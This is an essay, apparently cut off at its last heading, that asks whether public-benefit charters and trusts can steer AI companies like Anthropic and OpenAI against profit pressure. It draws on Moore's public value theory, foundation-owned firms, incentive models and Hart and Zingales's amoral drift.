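# Public value and AI company charters: can a public-benefit mandate replace shareholder incentives?

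## What Moore meant by public value, and why it is compared with shareholder value

In the study of public management, public value means the results a public organisation should produce, which are those that citizens, acting through their political institutions, judge worth their money and the use of state authority. Mark Moore, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, developed the idea in his 1995 book *Creating Public Value*. He wanted the head of a library or a police force to have an aim, as the head of a company has in pursuing shareholder value. The comparison is now also applied to artificial intelligence, where some of the leading developers are profit-seeking companies whose founders wrote a benefit to humanity into the charter, the company's legally binding certificate of incorporation. If public value can guide a public agency as profit guides a firm, perhaps such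 a charter can guide a firm in place of profit, or at least alongside it.

Suppose one of these companies has a new AI model ready to sell, but some of its researchers want three more months of safety testing. The delay would cost revenue, and the company might lose customers to a competitor. The staff own shares, so they would probably lose money too. Under its charter, the company exists to benefit humanity, but it is unclear how much weight that purpose carries against the revenue and the shares.

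### Shareholder value

Shareholder value is the financial worth of a company to its owners, used as the measure of its managers' success. Managers raise it by paying dividends or by making the shares worth more. In *Public value as the focus of strategy*, Moore (1994) gave a typical business-school account of how this works. Managers build an organisation that can make things customers will buy for more than they cost to produce, and keep doing so as tastes and technologies change. Profits measure how well the managers are doing in the short run, and the share price is a rougher measure of their long-run performance.

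*On Creating Public Value* (Moore and Khagram, 2004) sets out the two usual arguments for treating shareholder value as the proper aim of a company. The first is moral and legal. Shareholders own the firm and managers are their agents, so managers should serve them. The second is that shareholders who press for high returns benefit the whole economy, because they force managers to find cheaper ways of making what people want and to develop new things that people turn out to want. On this argument, shareholders' wealth is a means to wider prosperity, and competition eventually passes most of the gain to customers through lower prices and better goods.

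The second argument has a well-known flaw. In *The Aim of Managerial Work in the Private and Public Sectors*, a draft on the same subject, Moore (1993) wrote that profit creates a strong presumption that a firm has produced something of value, but added in a footnote that this was "not strictly true", because a firm can also impose costs on people outside the sale. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river. An AI company that released a dangerous model to keep up its sales would also impose such costs, and a public-minded charter exists to prevent that.

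### How Moore adapted the idea for government

Moore's idea of public value drew on business management. Around 1979 the Kennedy School sent him to Harvard Business School to learn what it knew about private management and bring back whatever would work in government. Moore and Khagram recall that the Kennedy School then assumed business had a great deal to teach. Over the next decade or so, scholars from the two schools worked on the problem with experienced public executives. They kept the business school's picture of the manager as "a restless value creator" who looks for better uses of the assets in hand rather than simply administering them. They also kept the idea that a manager's main job is to fit what the organisation can do to the world around it. But they changed the aim, reasoning that public managers should create public value just as private managers create private value.

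Moore expected the idea of public value to shock Americans. Many of them, he wrote in 1994, saw government as a referee or a necessary evil, not as something that could create value. Others would worry that the phrase was too open-ended and might encourage officials to pursue "self-serving or idiosyncratic notions of the public's interest" when that kind of initiative belongs to people who run for office. The second worry is more serious, and it applies at least as much to a company director who has promised to benefit humanity. Moore replied that political overseers bind public managers as tightly as customers bind private ones, but that the overseers want many different things and never fully reconcile them. In practice, the manager has to work out what the organisation should do, even if that isn't the manager's role in theory.

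Moore also had a political purpose. In *Reflections on The Public Value Project*, Moore (2018) described the term as a provocation, made at a time when politicians and economists increasingly treated the state as the unproductive part of society. The word "value" suited him because it suggested money and a bottom line, which appealed to conservatives, but also moral values. In *Mark H. Moore on public value*, an interview with Dearlove and Crainer (2007), he said one of his goals had been to prevent too great a shift towards private-sector management. So although the parallel with shareholder value is real, Moore drew it partly to show where it fails.

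Public value differs from shareholder value in who judges it. Customers decide whether a product is worth its price, and a firm's accounts total those decisions. Public managers lack such a measure and had tried several substitutes, which Moore reviewed in his 1994 article. They could carry out the legislature's mandate as efficiently as possible, but mandates are often vague. They could follow the professional standards of doctors, generals or teachers, but professionals have interests and fixed ideas of their own. Cost-benefit analysis was slow and expensive, and it seldom settled a political argument. The newest idea was to satisfy the "customers" of government, which Moore thought useful as a reminder to treat people decently but wrong as a definition of value. He observed that it would be absurd to define a police department's value by the satisfaction criminals take from being arrested.

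His other example came from the start of his career, when he evaluated publicly funded drug treatment programmes. He told Dearlove and Crainer that the addicts would have said they liked the programme if he had asked them, and that they kept coming back. A company would count that as success, but the taxpayers who funded the programme wanted the addicts to stop using drugs, stop committing crimes, find work and look after their families.

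For Moore, citizens and their representatives, acting through the collective processes of government, have the primary say in what is publicly valuable. A public agency runs on taxes and legal authority, which belong to everyone, so everyone has a claim to say what those resources are for.

According to Talbot (2006), in *The value of everything*, the Strategy Unit of the British Cabinet Office took up the idea of public value in about 2001 and reworked it in a discussion paper. In that paper, *Creating Public Value*, Kelly, Mulgan and Muers proposed public value as a yardstick for government, similar to shareholder returns in business. They argued that something has public value only if citizens will give something up for it, whether taxes, time, privacy or some of their freedom. They also acknowledged that the comparison is limited, because most public bodies have several objectives and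 no single bottom line. Shareholders may also disagree about how soon they want their returns, but they rarely disagree, as citizens do, about what justice requires.

### The strategic triangle in a town library

To make the idea usable, Moore and his colleagues built it into a diagram called the strategic triangle. A manager with a plan has to answer three questions: what public value it would create, where its legitimacy and support would come from, and whether the organisation has, or can find, the operational capacity to carry it out. Legitimacy and support come from what Moore called the authorizing environment, the people and bodies that grant a public manager money and authority and can withdraw them.

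The first chapter of the 1995 book explores this through a small case about a town librarian and latchkey children, who come to the library after school because their parents are still at work. An earlier draft, *Managerial Roles in Seeking Public Value* (Moore, 1990), describes the librarian's reasoning in some detail. She first thought the children were abusing the library, then began to wonder whether it should do something for them.

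An after-school reading programme at the library would clearly be convenient for working parents, but convenience to one group does not make it publicly valuable. The library was founded with the broad purpose of encouraging reading and cultural activities, and the programme fits that fairly easily. Solving the parents' child care problem could count as a welcome side effect. Elderly readers, however, want the rooms quiet, and taxpayers want to keep the library's costs down.

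The librarian cannot settle this by herself. She could put an item before the annual Town Meeting, ask the budget committee for money, or ask the selectmen, the town's elected executives, for a written policy. Moore thought she needed some such decision to put the programme on firm moral ground. By asking, she would also learn what concerns the town. It might want to protect other users of the library, or even to say whether both parents of a school-age child should be working. A good plan would have to take account of those concerns whichever body formally approved it.

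The librarian's own knowledge counted most on the question of capacity. Once she treated the children as an operational problem, she could consider several options: new staff schedules, some retraining, a different room layout, changed rules on who could use which space, volunteers, and perhaps a fee. Some of these rely on people who aren't on the library's payroll, which is typical. Moore and Khagram give the example of a school superintendent, who may get more from mobilising parents than from anything in the school budget.

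The three answers also have to fit together. *Creating Public Value*, a teaching note for city leaders (Moore, Moore and colleagues, 2020), calls this coherence. The means must be able to produce the ends, the ends must attract support, and the support must cover the costs. If the reading programme needs two extra librarians and the Town Meeting won't fund them, the plan fails even if everyone likes the idea.

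The library's founding document was vague, but Moore did not much mind. He read such mandates as unweighted lists of things the public values, because people often don't know how they would trade one good against another until somebody shows them a concrete choice. By that standard, a company charter that promises to benefit humanity can be useful even if it is vague. But the librarian could ask the townspeople what they meant, and it is much less obvious whom an AI company would ask.

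Moore came to think that the framework could apply to business. In 2004, he and Khagram argued that companies, too, depend on a kind of permission from society and should plan for it. By 2018 he accepted that private firms can create public value, disagreeing with scholars who wanted to keep the term separate from commerce. He counted ordinary prosperity as part of that value. He also allowed that private groups may use their own assets to pursue their own ideas of public value, within the law. The public becomes the proper judge when the assets belong to the public. An AI company that spends its investors' money is using private assets, so under his theory, it may aim at public value without showing that its own idea of public value is the right one.

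### Whether Moore wanted staff rewarded for public value

People who read about public value in an encyclopedia often find the stronger claim that a public organisation should reward its employees for pursuing public value, just as companies reward theirs for pursuing shareholder value. This matters for AI companies because, if the claim were part of a tested theory, a company with a public mission could look to that theory for a working substitute for shares and bonuses.

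In essays and drafts written between 1990 and 2018, Moore compares the aims of public and private managers, the evidence each can offer of success, and the people each has to satisfy. He does not seem to have proposed paying public employees, such as librarians or police officers, according to the public value they create. Two of his British followers, Coats and Passmore, called public value "the analogue of the desire to maximise shareholder value in the private sector" in *Public Value*, written for the Work Foundation, a think tank, in 2008. They complained that Moore's account was partial because he wrote so little about managing the people who deliver public services. They suggested that employers should motivate staff, and give them incentives, to see the service from the citizen's point of view.

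The encyclopedia version combines these two ideas and goes further than either. By "good work", Coats and Passmore meant secure jobs, interesting tasks, some control over how to do them, fair treatment, and a proper balance between effort and reward. None of this resembles a share in a company, which rewards an employee because its price rises when investors think the firm has become more valuable, and the employee can eventually sell it. Nobody can issue shares in the public value of a library, because it has no market price.

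Pay practices in business and government have differed widely. According to The Business of Government, performance pay is close to universal for white-collar workers in American companies, and managers' packages commonly include a chance to own stock. The General Schedule, the main pay scale for US federal employees, has instead raised salaries in virtually automatic steps. Even in business, employees' tasks can be only loosely tied to the owners' aim. Kelly and colleagues point out that a firm may do best for its shareholders by encouraging staff to think about quality and long-term customers rather than short-term profit. A firm can still tie employees more closely to the owners' aim by giving them shares, but a public agency has no equivalent, and Moore's theory does not supply one.

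### Companies with a public benefit in their charters

The public benefit corporation, or PBC, is the legal form that comes closest to putting public value inside a company. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Like any other company, it can raise money from investors, pay dividends and give its staff shares. The founders choose the benefit when they write the charter, whereas in Moore's theory citizens would choose it through their political institutions.

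The main AI developers differ in form:

- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a PBC, and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, takes part in choosing its directors.
- OpenAI builds and sells its products through OpenAI Group PBC, which a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls.
- Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation with no such benefit in its charter.
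- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, began as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and gave up that status the following year.

A charter might help the researchers who want three more months of testing in two ways. It might permit the delay, by protecting directors who choose it from the complaint that they have wasted the shareholders' money. Or it might motivate the delay, by making people in the company want to ask for it and the directors want to agree. A charter can easily do one without the other, and the same was true of the vote in Moore's library example. The Town Meeting could authorise an after-school programme, but its vote would not make the librarian care about the children. Moore wrote that an unimaginative librarian could doom the whole effort unless the parents turned it into a crusade.

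## The case that a charter can direct an AI company toward public benefit

Permission to delay a release has little effect if nobody in the company has a reason to delay, so anyone who thinks a charter can direct an AI company must explain why anyone there would use that permission. One reason is that the company needs the goodwill of people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

### Why a company might need public support

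Moore and Khagram asked why business strategy had no counterpart to the legitimacy and support in the strategic triangle. One answer is that customers supply both, because their payments keep the company going and suggest that it is doing something useful. Moore and Khagram accepted this as a good defence of making hula hoops, even though they admitted feeling sanctimonious about them.

Investors resemble a public manager's overseers more closely, since they also provide money based on what they are told the organisation will achieve. But public managers face much more argument, partly because disappointed citizens can usually only complain, whereas investors can sell their shares.

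Governments and towns can obstruct a company without buying from it or investing in it. Governments can regulate it, and towns can resist its plans. Employees and customers may also withhold effort or money because they dislike how it behaves. Moore and Khagram call the permission society gives a company a "license to operate". Capitalist societies usually grant it almost as a matter of right, but a company in an "intensely politicized" field has to earn it. Moore and Khagram thought the problem was growing because, as governments lost standing, people took to companies the demands they would once have taken to a legislature, and a public affairs department could hardly resolve the conflicts among those demands.

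An AI developer fits this description well. It needs governments to let it sell its models, towns to accept its data centres, and researchers to stay when they could easily work elsewhere. The three extra months of testing would therefore protect the developer as well as the people a faulty model might harm, because it could lose the support of all these groups at once after one serious accident.

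A manager who cared only about shareholders could accept all of this, because a company that loses its permission to operate also loses its profits. Moore and Khagram acknowledge that such a manager might choose the same strategy as one who felt responsible to everybody, but they expect the two to differ in doubtful cases. Nobody can calculate exactly how much a company must concede to outsiders to keep their cooperation. A manager who thinks the company exists for its shareholders will settle the doubt in their favour and regard that as a duty, while one who thinks the outsiders have a legitimate claim will concede more.

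A charter could matter when directors can't tell which choice would be more profitable. For example, if they don't know whether three more months of testing would pay for itself, a stated purpose of benefiting humanity gives them a respectable reason to approve it.

Shareholders who suspect a chief executive of giving too much away can still sell, protest, sue or back a takeover. Moore and Khagram thought it would take a brave executive to say openly that the company had strong duties to the general public. They argue for the strategic triangle but offer no evidence that companies using it behave differently. A company can also win support without producing any public benefit. Moore and Khagram list government affairs staff who work to ward off damaging laws among the ways companies already build legitimacy.

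### Anthropic's argument from outside costs and benefits

In 2023 Anthropic explained why it had added the Long-Term Benefit Trust when it was already a public benefit corporation. The explanation starts with harms and benefits to outsiders, which economists call externalities. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms. A patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack that an AI model made easier has no contract with the developer and no bargaining power.

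Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities of unprecedented size, possibly including threats to national security and humanity as well as gains in health and safety. The company argued that ordinary corporate governance would serve the public worse as these effects grew. Directors have an incentive to put stockholders' financial interests first, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them, and because directors often receive shares as part of their pay.

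Governments usually deal with externalities by regulating, but Anthropic argued that AI was advancing too quickly for law and social norms to keep up. Morley, Berger and Simmerman give the same account of the founders' thinking in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They were the company's outside lawyers on the trust's design, so they are well informed but hardly neutral.

Anthropic's designers did not think that becoming a public benefit corporation was enough, because that status does not make directors answer to the public or give them any personal reason to favour it. They therefore gave a special class of shares, with almost no financial value, to trustees who would eventually choose most of the board. Anthropic called this "a different kind of stockholder". These trustees serve the same stated purpose as the company, whereas most trustees serve named beneficiaries. A director who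 wants to stay on the board then has to satisfy people who will not profit from releasing a model early.

Anthropic meant the trust for rare decisions with extreme consequences, such as whether to rush a model to market or first examine it for catastrophic risks. It did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business. It thought public benefit and commercial success usually went together, because good safety research requires the most advanced models and sales help pay for them.

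This makes the claim more modest and easier to believe, because a company has to resist the profit motive only on the few occasions when a great deal depends on it. But somebody has to recognise those occasions, and people who believe that their company's success is good for safety can use that belief to justify almost any release.

The designers seem right that ordinary governance leaves out most of the people whom AI will affect. It is less clear that the trustees can represent those people, because the company chose the first trustees, who then choose their successors, so nobody outside has a vote. Morley and colleagues also describe a failsafe that lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to hold up as an example.

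### Staff who share the mission

Trustees can influence directors, but employees do most of a company's work. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Besley and Ghatak modelled organisations in which some workers care about the mission for its own sake, as doctors may care about saving lives. They concluded that such organisations can rely less on bonuses.

In their model, an employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals the worker's effort, e, which lies between 0 and 1 and costs the worker e²/2. The employer can't observe effort, so it offers a fixed wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to the worker, on top of any pay. θ is highest when worker and employer share a mission, lower when their missions differ, and zero if either cares only about money.

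The worker chooses the effort e that maximises e(b + θ) − e²/2, which is e = b + θ. Motivation (θ) therefore raises effort as much as a bonus (b) of the same size, but the employer doesn't have to pay for it. The employer chooses the bonus that maximises (π − b)(b + θ), which is b = (π − θ)/2, or zero if the worker values success more than the employer does.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.3 and makes an effort of 0.3. A worker who also values success for its own sake, with a θ of 0.2, gets a smaller bonus of 0.2 but makes a greater effort of 0.4. The employer's expected gain, before paying the fixed wage, rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

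That gain is (π + θ)²/4, so a change of plan helps the employer only if it raises π + θ. Besley and Ghatak used this to explain why public agencies so often resist reforms that make financial sense. It also gives a director who cares only about money a reason to respect the charter. If dropping the mission reduced θ from 0.2 to zero, the company would gain only if π, the value of success, rose from 0.6 to more than 0.8. A company deciding whether to skip the three months of testing should therefore weigh the extra revenue against how much skipping it would discourage its researchers.

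The model also predicts that when employers compete for staff, the only stable outcome is for people to work for employers who share their mission, because those pairs produce more. A charter could help by announcing the mission to applicants. Besley and Ghatak thought such sorting could matter in profit-making firms too, and gave the Body Shop, a cosmetics retailer, as an example. They also cited studies finding that for-profit hospitals in America used performance bonuses for managers more than nonprofit ones did. The model is one possible explanation for that difference.

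Some of the model's assumptions look doubtful for an AI company:

- Employers can see perfectly well who shares the mission. Real applicants who want the salary have every reason to say they do.
- A worker's motivation is fixed, so a large bonus does not weaken it. Besley and Ghatak acknowledge other economists who think that it might.
- The employer has enough money of its own. If outside funders want a different mission and attach conditions to their money, the staff may lose heart and work less well.

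Attractive offers elsewhere also raise the bonus a motivated worker needs. Suppose a rival's offer is so good that the employer would need a bonus of 0.5 to keep the worker who cares only about money and 0.3 to keep the motivated one. The mission still saves the employer 0.2, but the motivated worker's bonus has gone up by half. Besley and Ghatak saw signs of this in nonprofit hospitals, which tied top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as competition increased. AI researchers tend to have very good offers elsewhere, so a charter could probably reduce a developer's need for bonuses and shares but not remove it.

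Staff may also fear that their employer will change its mission after they join. Besley and Ghatak call this mission drift and say that it strengthens the case for a board of trustees to safeguard the mission. They also stress the need for a leader who believes in that mission. This makes Anthropic's trust look more useful, since it might reassure recruits as well as restrain directors.

The model, however, applies to any mission that staff believe in, good or bad. Researchers who joined a company to build the most powerful AI as quickly as possible would also work hard for small bonuses. Staff motivation depends on the mission they hold, which may not be the one in the charter.

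### Foundation-owned companies

Northern Europe has the longest record of companies that ordinary shareholders do not control. An enterprise foundation, also called an industrial foundation, is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business. Foundations control Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg in Denmark, Bosch in Germany and Rolex in Switzerland. These foundations have no owners who can demand dividends for themselves. The success of the companies suggests that a business can do well without such owners.

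The most detailed comparison is *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), which tracks 394 foundation-owned companies and about 50,000 others from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned sample comes from a Danish government register and excludes financial firms and very small companies.

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employees | 817 | 38 |
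| Equity as a share of total assets | 52% | 42% |
| Score on an index of long-term behaviour (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Of companies alive at age 30, share gone by age 60 | 30% | 80% |

The foundation-owned companies were much larger, which could explain some of these gaps. Thomsen and colleagues therefore adjusted for size and profitability, and also compared large companies only with each other. The foundation-owned ones still borrowed less, kept their managers longer, and were less likely to close or be taken over. The differences from family-owned companies were smaller, with no clear difference in closures and takeovers. The gap in long-term behaviour was small throughout. Among the larger companies, the foundation-owned ones scored lower on the investment part of the index.

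The survival figures may overstate the benefit of foundation ownership, because founders often hand a company to a foundation when it is about thirty years old, and companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Comparing survival between ages 30 and 60 largely avoids this problem, and the gap is still very wide. But Thomsen and colleagues could not tell how much of the gap the foundations caused, and they point out that founders who choose a foundation may already be running their companies for the long term.

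That study did not test whether long-term behaviour was profitable. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, had earlier studied the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992 and found, to his surprise, that the foundation-owned ones did slightly better than the others. The German evidence is less favourable. *Foundation Owned Firms in Germany* compares foundation-owned companies with similar family firms and describes the financial performance of the foundation-owned ones as "somewhat weak". Together, these results suggest that a company can do without profit-seeking owners and lose little or nothing financially, but not that it gains much.

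A further study, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, compared foundation-owned companies with one another. Henry Hansmann of Yale presented it in 2012, and the sample was 121 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, according to the notice of the talk in Tinbergen Institute's *ACLE Law & Economics Seminars Amsterdam* (2012). The study found that companies did better when there was more distance between the foundation and the company's management. The suggested reason is that distance made the foundation's board think like outside owners and concentrate on profitability. This makes these companies awkward evidence for a charter, because they seem to have done best when the foundation behaved most like a shareholder.

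In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), Eldar and Ørberg take this criticism further. They argue that Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg are run to make money, as their competitors are, rather than for a social mission, and that each company's foundation spends its share on good causes. In 2024 the Novo Nordisk Foundation received about $0.8 billion from the company and its other investments and made about $1.2 billion in grants. An AI developer run this way would sell whatever made the most money and give some of the proceeds to charity. It might do a lot of good, but its charter would not affect the three months of testing.

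Some evidence suggests that foundation ownership affects how companies behave as well as where their profits go. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a 28-country study in which foundation-owned firms scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings cover a company's general conduct, so they are only indirect evidence about a purpose as specific as the safe development of AI.

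Eldar and Ørberg also describe companies that nonprofits control to protect a mission. The closest to AI safety are probably DNV in Norway and Lloyd's Register in Britain, which certify safety in shipping and energy. A foundation holds all the votes in each company, and the profits go back into work such as safety research. These are good examples of the kind of company a charter is supposed to produce, but they are individual cases, and Eldar and Ørberg give no figures on their survival or profit.

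### Steadier markets and less outside capital

One objection is that foundation-owned companies have had an easier time than an AI developer will. Some of them sell beer or insulin, which people buy even in bad years. Eldar and Ørberg think that foundations keep companies like these because the income is so dependable.

Novo Nordisk's history suggests that the market was not always so favorable. In the 1990s and 2000s its diabetes research was in trouble, it was losing ground to competitors such as Sanofi, and drug companies were merging. The foundation's board refused to give up control unless a sale would clearly leave the foundation much better off. The company instead invested in GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity, a risky line of research that Roche and Eli Lilly had abandoned at the time because of severe side effects. That research eventually produced Ozempic and Wegovy. The Center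 for Corporate Governance's *Introduction to Enterprise Foundations* also lists the shipping group Maersk as foundation-owned, and shipping is an unsteady business.

But not every foundation kept its company. The Wellcome Trust in Britain owned a successful drug company, but by the 1980s the trust was struggling to fund both the company's research and its own charitable work. It sold its remaining shares to Glaxo in 1995. So foundation ownership can survive a turbulent market, but a foundation may still sell.

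The point about outside capital is harder to answer. Thomsen and colleagues say that foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their own growth. AI developers generally cannot, and Eldar and Ørberg note that building advanced AI costs far more than a nonprofit could normally raise through donations. They argue that investors gain influence even when the nonprofit keeps the votes, because the company depends on them. They think this happened at OpenAI, where the nonprofit's board gave way to the interests of Microsoft, a minority investor, before the 2025 restructuring.

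Supporters of charters can reply that some companies have raised money from investors without giving them control of the mission. At Cafédirect, a British company that sells fair-trade coffee, a nonprofit holds a special share with a veto over fundamental changes. At Triodos Bank, a Dutch ethical bank, investors have a financial interest but a foundation holds the votes. Better Society Capital, a British fund for social enterprises, has several large banks among its shareholders but limits their voting power and the profits it can pay out. Investors will accept such terms from companies like these, but an AI developer has to find many more such investors and raise much larger sums.

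## The case that profit will prevail

Investors who accept limits on their power can still sell their shares, and the buyers may care less about the mission. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart of Harvard and Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago explain how such sales can lead a company to pursue only money, even if its original owners cared about other goals. They think companies should pursue those goals if their owners care about them.

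### Why shareholders may want more than money

Hart and Zingales start from a 1970 article by Milton Friedman, who argued that executives work for a company's owners and should run it as the owners wish, which he said generally meant making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales agree that executives should serve the owners but deny that owners want only money. The people who ultimately own shares, often through a fund, also buy electric cars and fair-trade coffee. Someone who would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution would presumably want a company they partly own to do the same.

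Friedman's followers can reply that the company should earn what it can and let its owners do good with the proceeds. Hart and Zingales agree about charitable gifts, which shareholders can make as well as a company can. The reply fails when the harm is inseparable from the product. Their example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the kind used in mass shootings. Shareholders could spend their dividends on gun control, but it might be more efficient for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. Because a donation cannot undo a cyberattack, a dangerous AI model looks like the same kind of product.

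Another reply is that governments should deal with such harms. Hart and Zingales doubt that politics is efficient enough, and point out that some aims, such as treating workers with dignity, are very hard to write into regulation.

Some shareholders do seem to want more than money. Hart and Zingales (2022) described a dramatic increase in shareholder engagement on environmental and social issues, including pressure on companies to act in ways that might lower their market value.

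### How a buyer who cares only about money wins

Suppose a company can operate in a clean way or a dirty way. These figures come from the 2017 paper, with millions added:

- Clean: a profit of $100 million and no damage to anyone.
- Dirty: a profit of $150 million and $60 million of damage to outsiders.

Society as a whole is $10 million better off if the company stays clean. Each shareholder gives the damage some weight, λ, between 0 (no concern) and 1 (as much concern as for their own money). A shareholder votes for clean if 100 > 150 − 60λ, which requires λ to be more than 5/6. If every shareholder met this demanding standard, they would all vote for clean, and the company would be worth $100 million.

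Suppose the company has a million shares, each worth $100. A buyer who cares only about money offers $120 per share and announces that, after getting more than half the shares, they will force out the remaining owners at $110.

| What a shareholder gets per share | If the bid fails | If the bid succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sells to the buyer | $120, and can buy a share back for $100 | $120 |
| Keeps the share | A share worth $100 | $110 |

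Selling pays better whether or not the takeover succeeds. Each small shareholder also knows that their own decision will almost certainly not settle the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for it. They all sell, even though they would all have voted against the buyer's plan. The buyer pays $120 million for a company that will now earn $150 million, a gain of $30 million. The shareholders gain $20 million, and outsiders lose $60 million.

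Directors who expect a takeover may choose the dirty method before a bid arrives, since that raises the share price and leaves a buyer nothing to gain. Hart and Zingales call this tendency amoral drift.

A public-spirited buyer who wanted to clean up the dirty company would have to pay at least $150 million for it, and would then own a company worth only $100 million. Each person who cares about the damage would rather someone else took the $50 million loss, so takeovers push companies only towards the dirty choice.

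The argument depends on the assumption that people give weight to harm only when they feel responsible for it. Hart and Zingales cite evidence including an experiment in which between 10% and 25% of households did not answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling. A shareholder with stricter principles, who asked what would happen if everyone sold, would refuse the $120 if their λ was at least 1/3, because the extra $20 million would not justify the damage. Hart and Zingales think this is too much to expect, since anyone so principled would also never shirk at work or overcharge for a used car.

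They also wrote that American law had largely ended bids of this kind. A buyer can no longer easily threaten a much lower second price, and common takeover defences in effect force a buyer to win a vote. They thought some drift might remain because directors and fund managers wrongly believe that they must maximise financial value. Institutions held about 60% of shares in public companies at the time, against 27% for households, so this mistake could leave many people who would have voted for the clean option without a say.

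Hart and Zingales considered several defences for founders, including shares with extra votes and a board that chooses its own successors. They were sceptical of benefit corporations because they thought a mission would be hard to write clearly and harder to enforce. They favoured letting shareholders vote on broad company policy. A vote makes each shareholder feel responsible, but it can move a company towards its mission or away from it. It protects the mission only if most shareholders care enough, which in the example means a λ above 5/6.

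Competition makes the choice harder. A clean company may lose its customers to a dirty rival with lower costs, and the damage may happen anyway. Hart and Zingales asked whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would do if you didn't, but they did not answer the question. The researchers who want three more months of testing face a similar question, because customers may spend those months using a competitor's less carefully tested model.

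### Staff and suppliers as owners

A hostile buyer could not take over Anthropic in this way. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the board. But a company that is safe from takeover can still depend on people who want it to make money.

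*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Both had limited the power of their ordinary shareholders, but they had also given shares, or rights to future profits, to employees and large technology companies whose work or equipment they could not do without. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders".

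Start-ups pay people in equity because they have little cash and banks seldom lend to them. An employee who receives only a salary, or a supplier who receives only fees, has good reason to prefer a cautious company that will still exist in ten years. Once they own part of the company, they also gain if a risky strategy succeeds. Unlike ordinary shareholders, they can seriously harm the company by leaving.

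The chapter's main evidence is the removal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. The nonprofit board that dismissed him had no shareholders and no duty to make a profit, but he returned within days, after employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Investors had been pulling out of deals to buy the employees' shares. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman had once told an interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

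The chapter acknowledges that this account is partly speculation. Employees may also have liked Altman or thought the board had handled the dismissal badly, so it is unclear how much the money mattered. Still, the episode shows that a board can have complete legal control and be unable to carry out its decision.

One proposed remedy is for a company to borrow on unusual terms and pay staff and suppliers in cash, so that fewer of them need to become owners. For example, investors could lend at a low rate on condition that the debt turns into shares if the company abandons its mission. Those new shares would reduce existing owners' stakes, which gives the owners a reason to keep the mission. But few investors would lend on those terms, and AI developers need a great deal of money. The chapter concludes that if citizens believe AI is a serious threat, they should not rely on private arrangements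 of this kind.

### The need for capital

Anthropic was still a private company when the Harvard Law Review published that chapter. It first sold shares to the public in November 2026, in the largest offering on record. Anthropic (2026) reports proceeds of about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and an arm of TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price, and those shares generally carry no votes.

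Before the offering, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock. The shares opened 34% above the offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This does not necessarily bode well for the mission. In Hart and Zingales's example, investors who expect the company to stay clean will pay only $100 million for it. Anthropic's high price may mean that investors like the mission, or that they do not expect it to cost them much.

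The offering was still small beside what Anthropic has promised to spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives these figures from the company's amended filing of 10 November:

| Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | $70.7 billion |
| Expected before the end of 2030 | $451.6 billion |
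| Total, mostly for computing | $900.9 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At an annual rate, that is $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in the first 12 months. Revenue has been growing quickly, but that growth has to continue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's original filing: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly." Anthropic owes much of the committed money however little computing it uses, while many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

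Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of possible growth, so that it can still pay what it owes if demand is weak. This lowers the risk of running out of money, but Anthropic still needs to grow because its commitments are so large.

OpenAI is still privately owned, but it also depends on outside money. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. By December, it had lowered the valuation it sought from private investors to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

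### Influence without a vote

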